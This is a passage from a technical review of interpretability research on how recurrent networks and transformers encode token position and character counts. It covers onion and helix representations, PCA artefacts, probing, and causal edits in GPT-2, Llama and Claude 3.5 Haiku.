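| Real word to invented word | 0% | 17.3% | 63.1% | 72.3% |
| Invented word to real word | 10.2% | 22.7% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| Real word to real word | 56.8% | 70.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The subspace account does worst throughout. The spiral clearly outperforms the onion only when the edit has to create an invented word, and its advantage comes mostly from the fourth phoneme onward, where the decaying scales are close together. The spiral has fewer parameters than the onion (896 against 1,024), so extra flexibility does not explain this advantage. Adding the rotation to a purely decaying scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%.

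Other choices affected accuracy as much as the rotation did. Starting the spiral's phoneme vectors from the network's input vectors raised its accuracy from 72.0% to 80.7%, but the comparison with the onion used only the less successful starting point. A fit that let the scales vary freely across positions reached 78.0%, compared with 72.9% for the spiral. The spiral therefore describes this network better than the onion does, but incompletely. The evidence comes from a single trained network, and Csordás and colleagues' results suggest that a larger one might use subspaces.

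An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a hidden state and a cell state, which serves as its memory. Editing the cell state alone worked almost as well as editing both (88.8% against 89.9% in a filtered test), while editing the hidden state alone never worked. Researchers who save only an LSTM's hidden state would leave out the vector the decoder depends on for order.

Momeni and colleagues also analysed recordings from the auditory cortex of nine people. The change in brain response from one phoneme to the next shrank as the word went on, as both accounts predict, but they could not test for rotation with these data.

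### Probes that miss the order

Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from a GRU's final state. The onion probe picks the most likely token, subtracts that token's learned vector, scaled for its position, and then repeats the process. The table compares ordinary GRUs with GRUs that did not receive their own output as input while repeating the sequence.

| Probe | 64 entries | 64 entries, no feedback | 1,024 entries |
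|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% | 99% |
| Small neural network | 4% | 95% | 100% |
| Onion | 97% | 96% | 100% |

A researcher who used only the linear probe on the ordinary 64-entry GRU would wrongly conclude that its state held almost no information about order, since the network itself repeats 97% of sequences. Switching to a more powerful probe, the usual remedy, barely helps because the small neural network used as the probe predicts all the tokens at once. A new GRU decoder trained on the same states recovered 98% of sequences when it received its own output at each step, and 25% when it did not. This feedback matters because it lets the decoder remove one token before reading the next.

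The onion result is compatible with McCoy and colleagues' finding that a sum of token-position pairs describes GRU states well, because an onion state is such a sum, with a scale in place of a full position vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that are often combined under "linear representation", that a network stores features by adding vectors and that a linear probe can read them out. An onion state stores features by adding vectors, but a linear probe can't read them out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists onion representations among the counterexamples to the strong claim that networks represent every feature as a direction.

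The evidence for an onion representation is the gap between the onion probe's score and the linear probe's score, because the onion probe also does well on states that a linear probe can read. The gap is 96 points in the ordinary 64-entry GRU and 7 points in the one trained without feedback.

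## What shape does position take, and could the shape be an artefact?

A probe's score gives little idea of how a network arranges positions in its hidden states. The positions could run along a line, wind around a circle or each have their own direction. To find out, researchers usually average out the content of the texts and plot what remains. In several transformers, the plot shows a smooth curve, often a spiral. But most of these plots come from PCA, which can produce waves and arches even when the data contain none.

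### Splitting a hidden state into averages

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, average hidden states over texts, as Dong and colleagues did, and also over the positions within each text. At a given layer, they write the hidden state at position $t$ of text $c$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

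Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the hidden states, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the mean of text $c$ minus $\mu$. The residual is whatever is left. The calculation treats each entry of the vector separately, so an invented example needs only one entry:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Text mean | ctx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | −2 |
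| Text B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | +2 |
| Position mean | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | |
| pos | −2 | 0 | +2 | | |

The first value in text A is 1, the sum of 6 (the global mean), −2 (position), −2 (context) and −1 (residual). There is a residual because the entry rises by 3 per token in text A and by 1 in text B, while the position part rises by 2 per token in both.

The method misses any position signal that cancels when averaged across texts. If the values were 1, 2, 3 in text A and 3, 2, 1 in text B, every position mean would be 2 and the position part would be zero, even though the values track position perfectly within each text.

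Statisticians call this kind of split a two-way analysis of variance. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) used it in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* to separate recordings from animals' brains into a part that depends only on time and parts that depend on the stimulus or the animal's decision. Ordinary PCA had mixed these influences in the same components.

### Position curves from GPT-2 to Llama 2

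Song and Zhong applied the split to 6,400 texts of 512 tokens, leaving out the first token because it distorts the plots. They estimated how many directions the position means occupy beyond noise. For the strength in the table, they compared the largest spread of the position means in any direction with that of the full hidden states. The last column is the cosine similarity between position and context means. All values are averages over layers, for text from web pages.

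| Model | Encoding | Directions | Strength | Similarity to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned table | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned table | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

About ten directions is very few for hidden states with 768 to 4,096 entries. A small character-level model that Song and Zhong trained on Shakespeare used about eight.

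Song and Zhong conclude that position and context are nearly orthogonal, which would let attention heads respond to one without interference from the other. This fits GPT-2 and BERT, where the similarity between position and context is below 0.1, which they give as the chance level. It fits BLOOM and Llama 2 less well, and Llama 2's similarity on Wikipedia text was 0.32.

In GPT-2, the strength stays above 0.97 through layer 8 and falls to 0.08 at the last layer, which agrees with the other evidence that position fades near the output. The curve in the middle layers is not just the input table carried forward. After one layer, the hidden states are about 11 times as long as the input vectors and nearly perpendicular to them.

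The curves also differ in shape. Dividing the total variance of the position means by the variance along their strongest direction gives 1 for a straight line and 2 for an evenly spaced circle. Song and Zhong's values for GPT-2 are close to 2 in nearly every layer. For Llama 2, the ratio is between 1.00 and 1.05 in most layers, so almost all the variation lies along one direction.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) suggests what that direction may be. In its plots of LLaMA's averaged hidden states, the early positions form a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones. The pattern disappears after the first few components. The tail agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that only about the first four position vectors are distinct after the first layer of a RoPE model. A spiral would therefore describe only a small part of the variation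 in Llama 2's position curve.

BERT's curve is more complicated and has higher frequencies, which Song and Zhong tentatively put down to its different training task.

Such curves could arise because texts tend to open and develop in similar ways. Song and Zhong tested this by giving BLOOM random tokens. The curve persisted, and the ten lowest frequencies accounted for 96% of the pattern of similarities between positions.

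### The helix in GPT-2's position table

GPT-2 has a table with one learned vector for each of 1,024 positions, so no averaging is needed at its input. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* notes that Scherlis in 2022 and Yedidia in 2023 had already shown that these vectors form a kind of helix. In GPT-2 Small, three directions account for about 90% of the vectors' variance. Along those directions, the vectors wind around an axis as position increases, with outliers at the first and last positions. The shape is much less regular in the larger GPT-2 XL.

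One explanation for the curve is that attending a fixed distance back would be hard if position were stored as a single number along a straight line. If position $t$ has the vector $t\,u$ for some direction $u$, the attention score of a given query changes linearly with the key's position $j$. The highest score is then always at one end of the visible text, so the head can attend most to the newest token or the first one, but not to the token five places back.

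On a circle, a head can do this with one fixed rotation. Let the vector for position $t$ be $(\cos\omega t, \sin\omega t)$. If the query matrix turns every vector back by an angle $\omega N$, the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is

$$\cos\big(\omega(i - j - N)\big),$$

which peaks when $j$ is $N$ places before $i$. The peak is blunt if the circle turns slowly. With one turn every 500 tokens, a key one place away from the peak has a score only 0.00008 lower. A head would need very large weights to pick out a single token this way, so a slow helix is better suited to rough distances.

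A second explanation for the helix is that the network has limited space in which to separate positions. Layer normalisation rescales each vector, so the network cannot easily use differences in length. A curve that bends can keep 1,024 points apart without moving far from the origin. A helix advances along its axis as it turns, so it doesn't repeat positions after one turn as a circle would. Neither explanation accounts for the differences between models.

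*Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) compared learned position tables by measuring cosine similarity between the vectors for different positions. If the vectors form a helix, similarity falls as two positions move apart, then rises again as the curve completes a full turn.

| Model | Training text | Similarity between positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Web pages | Periodic |
| OPT | General text | Periodic at 350 million parameters, mostly not at 125 million or at 1.3 billion and above |
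| Galactica | Academic papers | Periodic in smaller models, close to a steady decline at 6.7 billion |
| CodeParrot | Python code | Periodic at 110 million, with a different pattern at 1.5 billion |

Not every learned table therefore needs a helix. The peaks fall at different distances in different models, so they probably don't reflect the typical length of a sentence or paragraph. Luo and Love also examined versions of GPT-2 trained on neuroscience articles in forward, backward or shuffled order. Similarity in these models declined weakly up to about 450 tokens, dipped below zero and returned to zero, so this pattern evidently doesn't require normal word order.

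Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillations are useful or an artefact of training. They suggest that periodicity might help a model distinguish positions that are far apart.

### How PCA makes waves

A plot can also contain oscillations that the data do not. In 2023, the neuroscientist Shinn showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same shape but start at different times. In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can therefore have similar components.

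Konstantin (2012) drew 50 random numbers, repeated each five times to make a signal of 250 values, and made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount with the end wrapping round to the start. The covariance between two places in the signal then depends only on the distance between them. Any table with that property has sines and cosines as its principal components, whatever the original signal looked like. Something similar could happen with hidden states if, for example, every text contained a heading at a slightly different position.

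Such artefacts have misled researchers before. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* mentions a 1994 book on human genes that applied PCA to genetic data and found periodic effects, which later work traced to PCA itself.

For smooth data, consider an invented network with a "thermometer" code for position. At position $t$, the first $t$ entries of the hidden state are 1 and the rest are 0, so position 3 of 5 is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Each entry switches on once and stays on, and nothing oscillates. The dot product of the states at positions $s$ and $t$ is the number of entries they share:

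$$x_s \cdot x_t = \min(s,t)$$

PCA gives each position a score $u_t$ on each component. After subtraction of the mean, the scores add up to zero and satisfy

$$\sum_t \min(s,t)\,u_t = \lambda u_s + \text{constant},$$

where $\lambda$ is proportional to the component's variance. Now compare this equation at three neighbouring positions, by adding the outer two and subtracting twice the middle one. The constant drops out. On the left, only the term for $t = s$ survives, because $\min(s,t)$ has a kink there and is straight elsewhere. This leaves

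$$u_{s+1} - 2u_s + u_{s-1} = -\frac{u_s}{\lambda}.$$

The curvature of the scores is proportional to minus their value, which is the property that defines a sine or cosine wave. Because the scores sum to zero, the wave must also be flat at both ends of the text. Only whole numbers of half-waves fit, so for a text of $n$ tokens the $k$-th component is approximately

$$u_k(t) = \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right]} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

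The variances fall as $1/k^2$. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, component $k$ has a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The scores below are scaled to match those variances:

| Place in the text | Start | One quarter | Middle | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Component 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
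| Component 3 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.33 |

If $x$ is the first score and $y$ the second, then $y = x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Plotting $y$ against $x$ gives a parabola, often described as an arch or horseshoe. Adding the third component gives a twisted curve that a reader could take for part of a helix.

A random walk gives the same result. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied walks in which each point is the previous one plus a random step. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to each other. Two points on the walk share the steps up to the earlier one, so their dot product is again close to $\min(s,t)$. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted cosines. The steps can have any distribution, as long as their mean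 is zero and they vary in enough directions. According to a comment on the blog post *the purposeful drunkard*, the first component's share of the variance tends to be at least 61% even with fewer dimensions than steps.

A network that only added up the vectors of the words it read would trace a random walk through each text. PCA on a single text would show an arch with the tokens in order, and a linear regression on the first component alone would predict their positions with an R² of 0.986. The same regression would fail on another text, because the walk would go in different directions.

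Song and Zhong's own theorem makes a related point for curves in general. Let $G$ be the table of cosine similarities between position means, for $T$ positions. They show that some combination of the $k$ lowest-frequency cosine waves, $\hat{G}_k$, satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\lVert G - \hat{G}_k \rVert \le \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,D_m,$$

where $D_m$ measures how abruptly the table changes, using differences of order $m$ along both its rows and columns. If $D_2$ is modest, for example, doubling the number of waves cuts the maximum error to a quarter. Song and Zhong offer this as an explanation of why position means form a low-dimensional spiral. It also means that a network need not have anything resembling a spiral code for its position means to look like one, provided that the similarities between them change smoothly.

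### Checking the curve

A plotted curve may come from leftover content instead of position, as with the random walk. Even if position does affect the hidden states, the waves may come from PCA, as with the thermometer code.

Averaging over many unrelated texts gives limited protection against the first problem. The mean of 6,400 independent random walks is also a random walk, with steps 80 times shorter, and PCA produces the same arch at any scale. A better test is to split the texts in half, find the components from one half and project the position means of the other half onto them. The effects of content that remain after averaging point in unrelated directions in the two halves, so a false arch will mostly disappear from the projection, while a real effect of position will still be visible.

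The thermometer code would pass this test, because it is the same in every text. A researcher can check whether the waves are real by measuring similarities between the original vectors, without PCA. For the thermometer code, the cosine similarity between positions $s < t$ is $\sqrt{s/t}$, which only falls as $t$ increases. The repeated rises and falls that Luo and Love found in GPT-2's table are therefore evidence of real periodicity, and PCA cannot have caused them. A single dip below zero would be weaker evidence, since subtracting the mean can produce one.

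The components' frequencies also help distinguish a real circle from an artefact. In the false series, every component has a different frequency, starting with half a wave over the whole text. A real circle gives two components with the same frequency and equal variance, a quarter of a cycle apart. Data that wrap round, like Konstantin's shifted copies, also give such pairs, but positions in a text do not wrap round.

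The variance shares alone may be weak evidence on whether the shape is an artefact. Song and Zhong's figures imply that the first component has between 49% and 53% of the variance of GPT-2's position means through layer 10. A random walk would give 61%, but other smooth data with no oscillation could give the same share as GPT-2.

Simulated data can provide a comparison closer to the hidden states. One simple method is to take the differences between successive position means, flip the sign of each at random and add them up again. This produces a random path with steps of the same sizes. If the original steps tend to continue in the same direction, this path will be too jagged, and a fairer match is Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's walk with momentum, where each step keeps a fraction of the previous one. They also analysed walks with a steady drift. The first principal component follows the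 drift and the others behave like those of an ordinary random walk, so a position code that is a straight line plus some wandering could look curved.

A path can be smooth over short distances without producing an arch. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein pulled a random walk 10% of the way back to the origin at each step, the curves were unrecognisable after 1,000 steps. The position of such a walk depends little on where it was a few dozen steps earlier.

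Another check is to predict the vectors at held-out positions. Leaving out every second position is a weak test, because points between neighbours are easy to guess on any smooth curve. A harder test would be to fit a helix to positions 1 to 700 and predict the vectors for positions 701 to 1,000. The helix should also fit single tokens, not only averages. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared the two for a helix that tracks the number of characters in a line of text.

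The evidence for the spiral in Momeni and colleagues' recurrent network comes from cross-validated edits to the network's state, not from how the spiral looks in a plot.

### A helix from nuclear physics

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors for these numbers formed a helix, and the researchers considered whether PCA had created it.

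Their first argument was that the network still predicted well when they kept only a few components and set the rest to zero. This is weak evidence against an artefact, because the first 12 components of a random walk contain about 95% of its variance. Keeping only those components would also preserve most of the information in random-walk vectors.

Their second, better argument is that the plots separated even from odd numbers. In a random walk, a pattern that alternates at every step has the smallest variance, so it would not stand out among the leading components. Protons and neutrons tend to form pairs, which gives a physical reason for the pattern.

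Kitouni and colleagues also fitted a helix to the vectors and changed its dimensions. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted binding energies (the energies that hold nuclei together) by a constant amount. Widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. The helix appeared only in networks that had learned to predict binding energy. These results connect the helix to what the network computes, which a plot alone could not do. An equivalent experiment on GPT-2 would change the radius or pitch of its position helix and measure the effect on attention at different distances.

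### What a smooth curve still establishes

If a curve reappears in new texts, position affects the hidden states, and nearby positions affect them in similar ways. This holds even when PCA creates the waves. The thermometer code, for example, contains no oscillation, but its entries add up to the exact position.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes a similar case with word vectors. Its theory predicts that the vectors for years will have wave-shaped components if how often two years appear together in text depends mainly on the number of years between them. PCA plots showed the predicted curves. Although the waves were a consequence of smooth, regular statistics, linear probes could recover the year from them.

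Smoothness can also affect what a model does. Song and Zhong isolated the part of GPT-2's attention scores that comes from position alone. In more than 43% of heads, this part peaked at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. If the scores change smoothly, tokens just before that position must also score highly, so the head will tend to attend to recent tokens. This argument works for any smooth curve, not only a helix.

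Not every transformer's position means form a smooth curve. Song and Zhong trained a small model to add numbers of 5 to 10 digits and found abrupt jumps in the similarities between its position means. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about 50% of the pattern, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. A version with RoPE had similar jumps. Addition depends on the place of every digit, and the original model still did it with over 99% accuracy on numbers of the lengths it had trained on. On shorter numbers, its accuracy was between 8% and 33%. Song and Zhong suspect that the jumps caused this failure, but they did not test a model that had learned the same task and had a smooth curve.

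## Do models use the position that probes find?

Later layers may not use position even when it forms a clear curve or a probe can recover it accurately. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested how well language models predict line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, and how well a linear probe recovers each token's distance in characters from the last line break. The probe did slightly better on Pythia-160m (an R² of 0.744) than on the larger Pythia-410m (0.724). Yet Pythia-160m predicted only 36% of the line breaks, compared with 64% for Pythia-410m.

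Researchers test whether a model uses encoded position by editing its hidden states, but most of these experiments are about counts other than the token index, such as the number of characters in a line, the number of words left in a sentence or an item's place in a list.

### Erasing, swapping and moving

The simplest edit erases part of a hidden state. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, then $UU^{\top}h$ is the part of the state $h$ that lies along them, and

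$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

removes it. If predictions get worse, the network needed something in those directions, though perhaps not position, since the same directions may carry other information. Researchers usually erase random directions as a control. This is a lenient comparison, because a few random directions out of thousands contain very little of the state. It is more convincing if only the predictions that depend on position get worse.

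An erasure that does not hurt the model's performance can also mislead, because a probe's weights may not point in the direction where the network stores position. Suppose a state has two entries, $(t+n,\ n)$, where $t$ is position and $n$ is unrelated variation. A linear probe recovers $t$ exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first. Erasing the probe's direction, $(1,-1)$, leaves both entries equal to $n + t/2$. If $t$ runs from 1 to 150 and $n$ has a standard deviation of 5, a new probe would still recover position with an R² of 0.95. Erasing the first entry instead would remove position completely.

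Researchers can also swap states between inputs, a method known as activation patching. They run the model on two texts, copy a hidden state from one run into the other and check whether the output follows the copy. Copying a whole state transfers everything in it, so some experiments copy only the part along chosen directions:

$$h' = h + UU^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h)$$

This edit can create an effect that the network doesn't normally have. Suppose the first entry of a state holds position but no later layer reads it, and the second entry is always 0 but would change the output if it were nonzero. Swapping along the direction $(1,1)$ from position 10 to position 20 turns $(10, 0)$ into $(15, 5)$. The nonzero second entry changes the output, so the network seems to use position even though it normally doesn't.

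If the researcher has averaged the hidden states at each position, a third edit moves a state along the resulting curve. Replacing the average for position $t$ with the average for position $s$ gives

$$h' = h - \mu_t + \mu_s,$$

which leaves the rest of the token's state as it was.

All these edits can produce states that the network never reaches by itself. For example, if positions lie on a circle, erasing the plane of the circle puts every state at the centre, where no real token lies. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural and edited states for three common methods. Each method pushed states away from their natural distribution, even when the edit followed a single average difference and changed the model's behaviour as intended. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited directions can control the output, but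 the model may normally work in another way.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

The most detailed evidence that a language model uses a count of this kind comes from Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text.

In one of their prompts, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the element were tin, the word would fit. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out the number of characters in the line, the width of earlier lines and the length of a word it has not yet written.

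Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

After layer 1, a linear probe recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three principal components. Six components captured 95% of the variance. As the gap between counts grows, the similarity between their averages falls below zero and then rises again, so the twists are not just a product of the PCA plot.

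They also described the curve using a dictionary of 10 million features. Each feature is a direction that a separate network learned in order to reconstruct the model's states from a few features at a time. Ten of these features respond to the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and usually two are active at once. The ranges are wider at higher counts. The ten features together reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location.

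The model builds the count from token lengths. In layer 0, several attention heads attend to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line and then spread their attention over recent tokens. If a head makes this change after $s$ tokens and can spread its attention over $r$ more, its output indicates roughly

$$4s \ \text{characters at first, and later} \ \ 4(s+r),$$

because an average token has about four characters. The head then corrects this estimate if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. The heads change over at different distances, so their sum is much more precise than any one of them. Five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

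### Comparing the count with the line width

The hidden state at each line break contains the width of the line that just ended. Another group of heads, called boundary heads, compares that width with the current count. To see how, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for every count and every width and compared the probes' directions. In the 2026 archival version of the paper, they report that the directions for count $i$ and width $k$ are most similar when $i = k$, but even then the cosine similarity is only about 0.25.

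A boundary head multiplies the counts by its query matrix and the widths by its key matrix. The similarity between the results peaks at nearly 1, where the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the line width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

A single boundary head gives similar output for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model uses sets of about three heads, each with a different offset between count and width. Their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions on which every number of remaining characters has its own point.

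Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues computed such a boundary from average states and tested it on real text. It ranked a true line break above another token 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

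### Editing the count

Gurnee and colleagues erased the leading principal components of the character-count averages at one early layer. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks, but its other predictions hardly changed. General damage would have affected both, so this is good evidence that predicting line breaks depends on the erased directions.

They then edited the model's count in the aluminum prompt. At the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average for a different one. Changing the states only within the six-dimensional count subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar edits to the two-dimensional curve for remaining characters also controlled the prediction. The text reports these edits for a single prompt, but the results agree with those from the erasure tests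 on the whole dataset.

The correct answer in that prompt changes at 40 characters, only two below the true count. An exact counter would switch answers abruptly at 40. The model is less precise, since probes trained to pick the exact count from its states were typically off by 5 characters.

Another test changed the text instead of the hidden states. In records of edits to computer code, the marker "@@" can show where a line's content begins, and some of the counting heads attend to it as they would to a line break. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, these heads attended to it, and the model, which had originally given a line break a probability of 0.79, no longer favoured one. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from code, and strings that drew more attention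 from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. The inserted text is unusual, but the model computed every hidden state in this test itself.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They learned from the features which counts to look for.

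### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech looked for the same count in models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped to 150 characters per line. The table gives the layer where a linear probe worked best, the probe's R² there, and the share of line breaks that the model predicted.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 77.9% |
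| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 62.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 63.9–75.1% (range for Gemma-3 models) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 12.3–19.7% (range for GPT-2 models) |

GPT-2 has the weakest count and is also the worst at predicting line breaks. Size doesn't explain this, since even GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7% of the breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that the models saw different amounts of formatted text in training. Poor probe results don't always go with poor predictions, though. A linear probe recovers the count poorly from Gemma-3-4B, but its model family predicts most line breaks. Gemma-3-4B's representation of the count may be too curved for a linear regression to fit well.

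In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the probe already worked well after layer 1. The best layer for probing in the open models was never one of the first two. T-Tech describes its probe results as correlational and did not edit the hidden states.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, where a linear probe for the character count peaked at layer 5 with an R² of 0.86. At a line width of 150 characters, the model normally broke the line 7.6 characters too early. This rose to 22.5 characters after erasing the top three principal components of the layer 5 hidden states averaged by character count. Erasing random directions had no effect.

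The same study defined a helix with three linear probes, one for the count and two for its place on a circle. Erasing those three directions had little effect at widths up to 150. Both sets of directions were derived from the count, but only the principal components of the averages mattered to the model at these widths. This may be because a probe can use directions that subtract unrelated variation, as in the toy example.

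Copying in a better helix barely helped either. The researchers had trained a copy of the model to place its counts on an ideal helix, which cut the average error across widths from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Transferring just the three helix coordinates from this copy into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Transferring the 1,024 directions in which the two models' states differed most reduced it to 9.3, so the training had evidently improved much besides the helix.

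The helix may not extend beyond the range the researchers tested. Its best-fitting period was 155 characters, close to the length of the longest lines they used to find it, so the curve makes only about one turn. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the relevant directions for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300.

### Counting down to a target length

A similar mechanism helps Llama-3.1-70B write to a given length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave the model prompts such as "10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". They swapped the hidden states at the token "-word", which follows the number, between pairs of prompts that differed in target length, and measured whether the model then tried to end the sentence at the other prompt's length.

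The swap worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and had almost no effect after that. By then, three attention heads had passed the length to later tokens. Their combined output grows steadily as the sentence nears its target length. A probe of a later layer could therefore still find the length at "-word", even though the information there is no longer important for ending the sentence.

Dunefsky and colleagues then removed the explicit number. They gave the model two random strings of equal length, followed by a third that it had to end at the same length. When they replaced the states at the closing marks of the first two strings with states from a prompt with shorter strings, the model ended the third string close to the shorter length. It did this nearly as well as when it read the shorter strings directly.

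The three heads share a key matrix. The target lengths in their keys and the current positions in their queries lie on two curves, aligned so that a position is most similar to the target length it matches. Gurnee and colleagues found the same arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The swaps show that the stored length affects the output, but the evidence for the shape of the curves comes from plots and similarities.

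### Brackets, indentation and tables

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They examined four kinds of ordered quantity: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation level of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of a number rounded down to a power of ten.

One principal component captured over 90% of the variance in the averages for bracket depth and table columns. Indentation needed two or three components to reach 90%, table rows needed one to four, and number size needed four or five. The averages for number size showed no clear order, although a linear probe recovered number size with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69.

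The result for brackets is weaker than it looks. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, while depth 0 stood apart. One outlier can make a single component account for most of the variance even if the depths don't form an orderly curve. Probes for bracket depth scored at least 99% on training data but only 53% to 57% on test data, where guessing gives about 9%. Bassi and Tomar think the probes learned shortcuts from the bracket characters themselves.

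Attention heads also differed between models. For each head, Bassi and Tomar measured how much its query matrix changed the relative distances between the averages, on a scale where 0 means no change. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. The Qwen heads kept the indentation levels in order, as the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do with character counts. For number size, Qwen's heads rearranged the averages almost as much but did not keep them in order.

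Bassi and Tomar then swapped the three leading directions between tokens with different values. In Gemma-2-2B, this cut the accuracy of the indentation probe from 93% to 43%, while swapping random directions made almost no difference. But they measured the effect on the probe, not on the text the model generates. Changing the count in a hidden state will change the output of a probe for that count even if no later layer uses it, so the test cannot show whether the models use the count. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge this and say that their test shows where the information is concentrated.

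### When the count starts to matter

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari tracked how a small transformer represented the character count as it learned to break synthetic text into lines of one fixed width. In one abrupt change during training, an ordered curve for the count appeared and the network's line-break predictions became accurate.

Early in training, erasing the count subspace had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, the same erasure harmed the line-break predictions more and more. Starting the network with smaller weights slowed this change.

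This is better evidence than erasing the subspace only at the end of training, because it shows that the subspace becomes more important as the skill develops. It does not show that the network ever has a good count but ignores it, since the curve had not yet formed when the erasure was harmless. Every line also had the same width, so the network could succeed by learning one threshold, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku must compare the count to a width.

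### GPT-2 can find the previous token without exact positions

GPT-2 receives the exact index of every token, but some of its most order-sensitive attention heads can work without the index. A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. The model needs this information to copy text, because copying depends on which word followed which.

One test of these heads averages GPT-2 Small's position vectors in blocks of ten, so that ten tokens in a row receive the same vector. The output hardly changes. When prompted to repeat "apple orange", the model still gives the correct first word a probability of over 99%, and reversing the two words in the prompt reverses the prediction. Performance starts to break down only with blocks of about 50 to 100. This edit is also less likely than most to produce unnatural states, because the position vectors lie on a slowly turning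 helix and the average of ten neighbouring vectors stays close to it.

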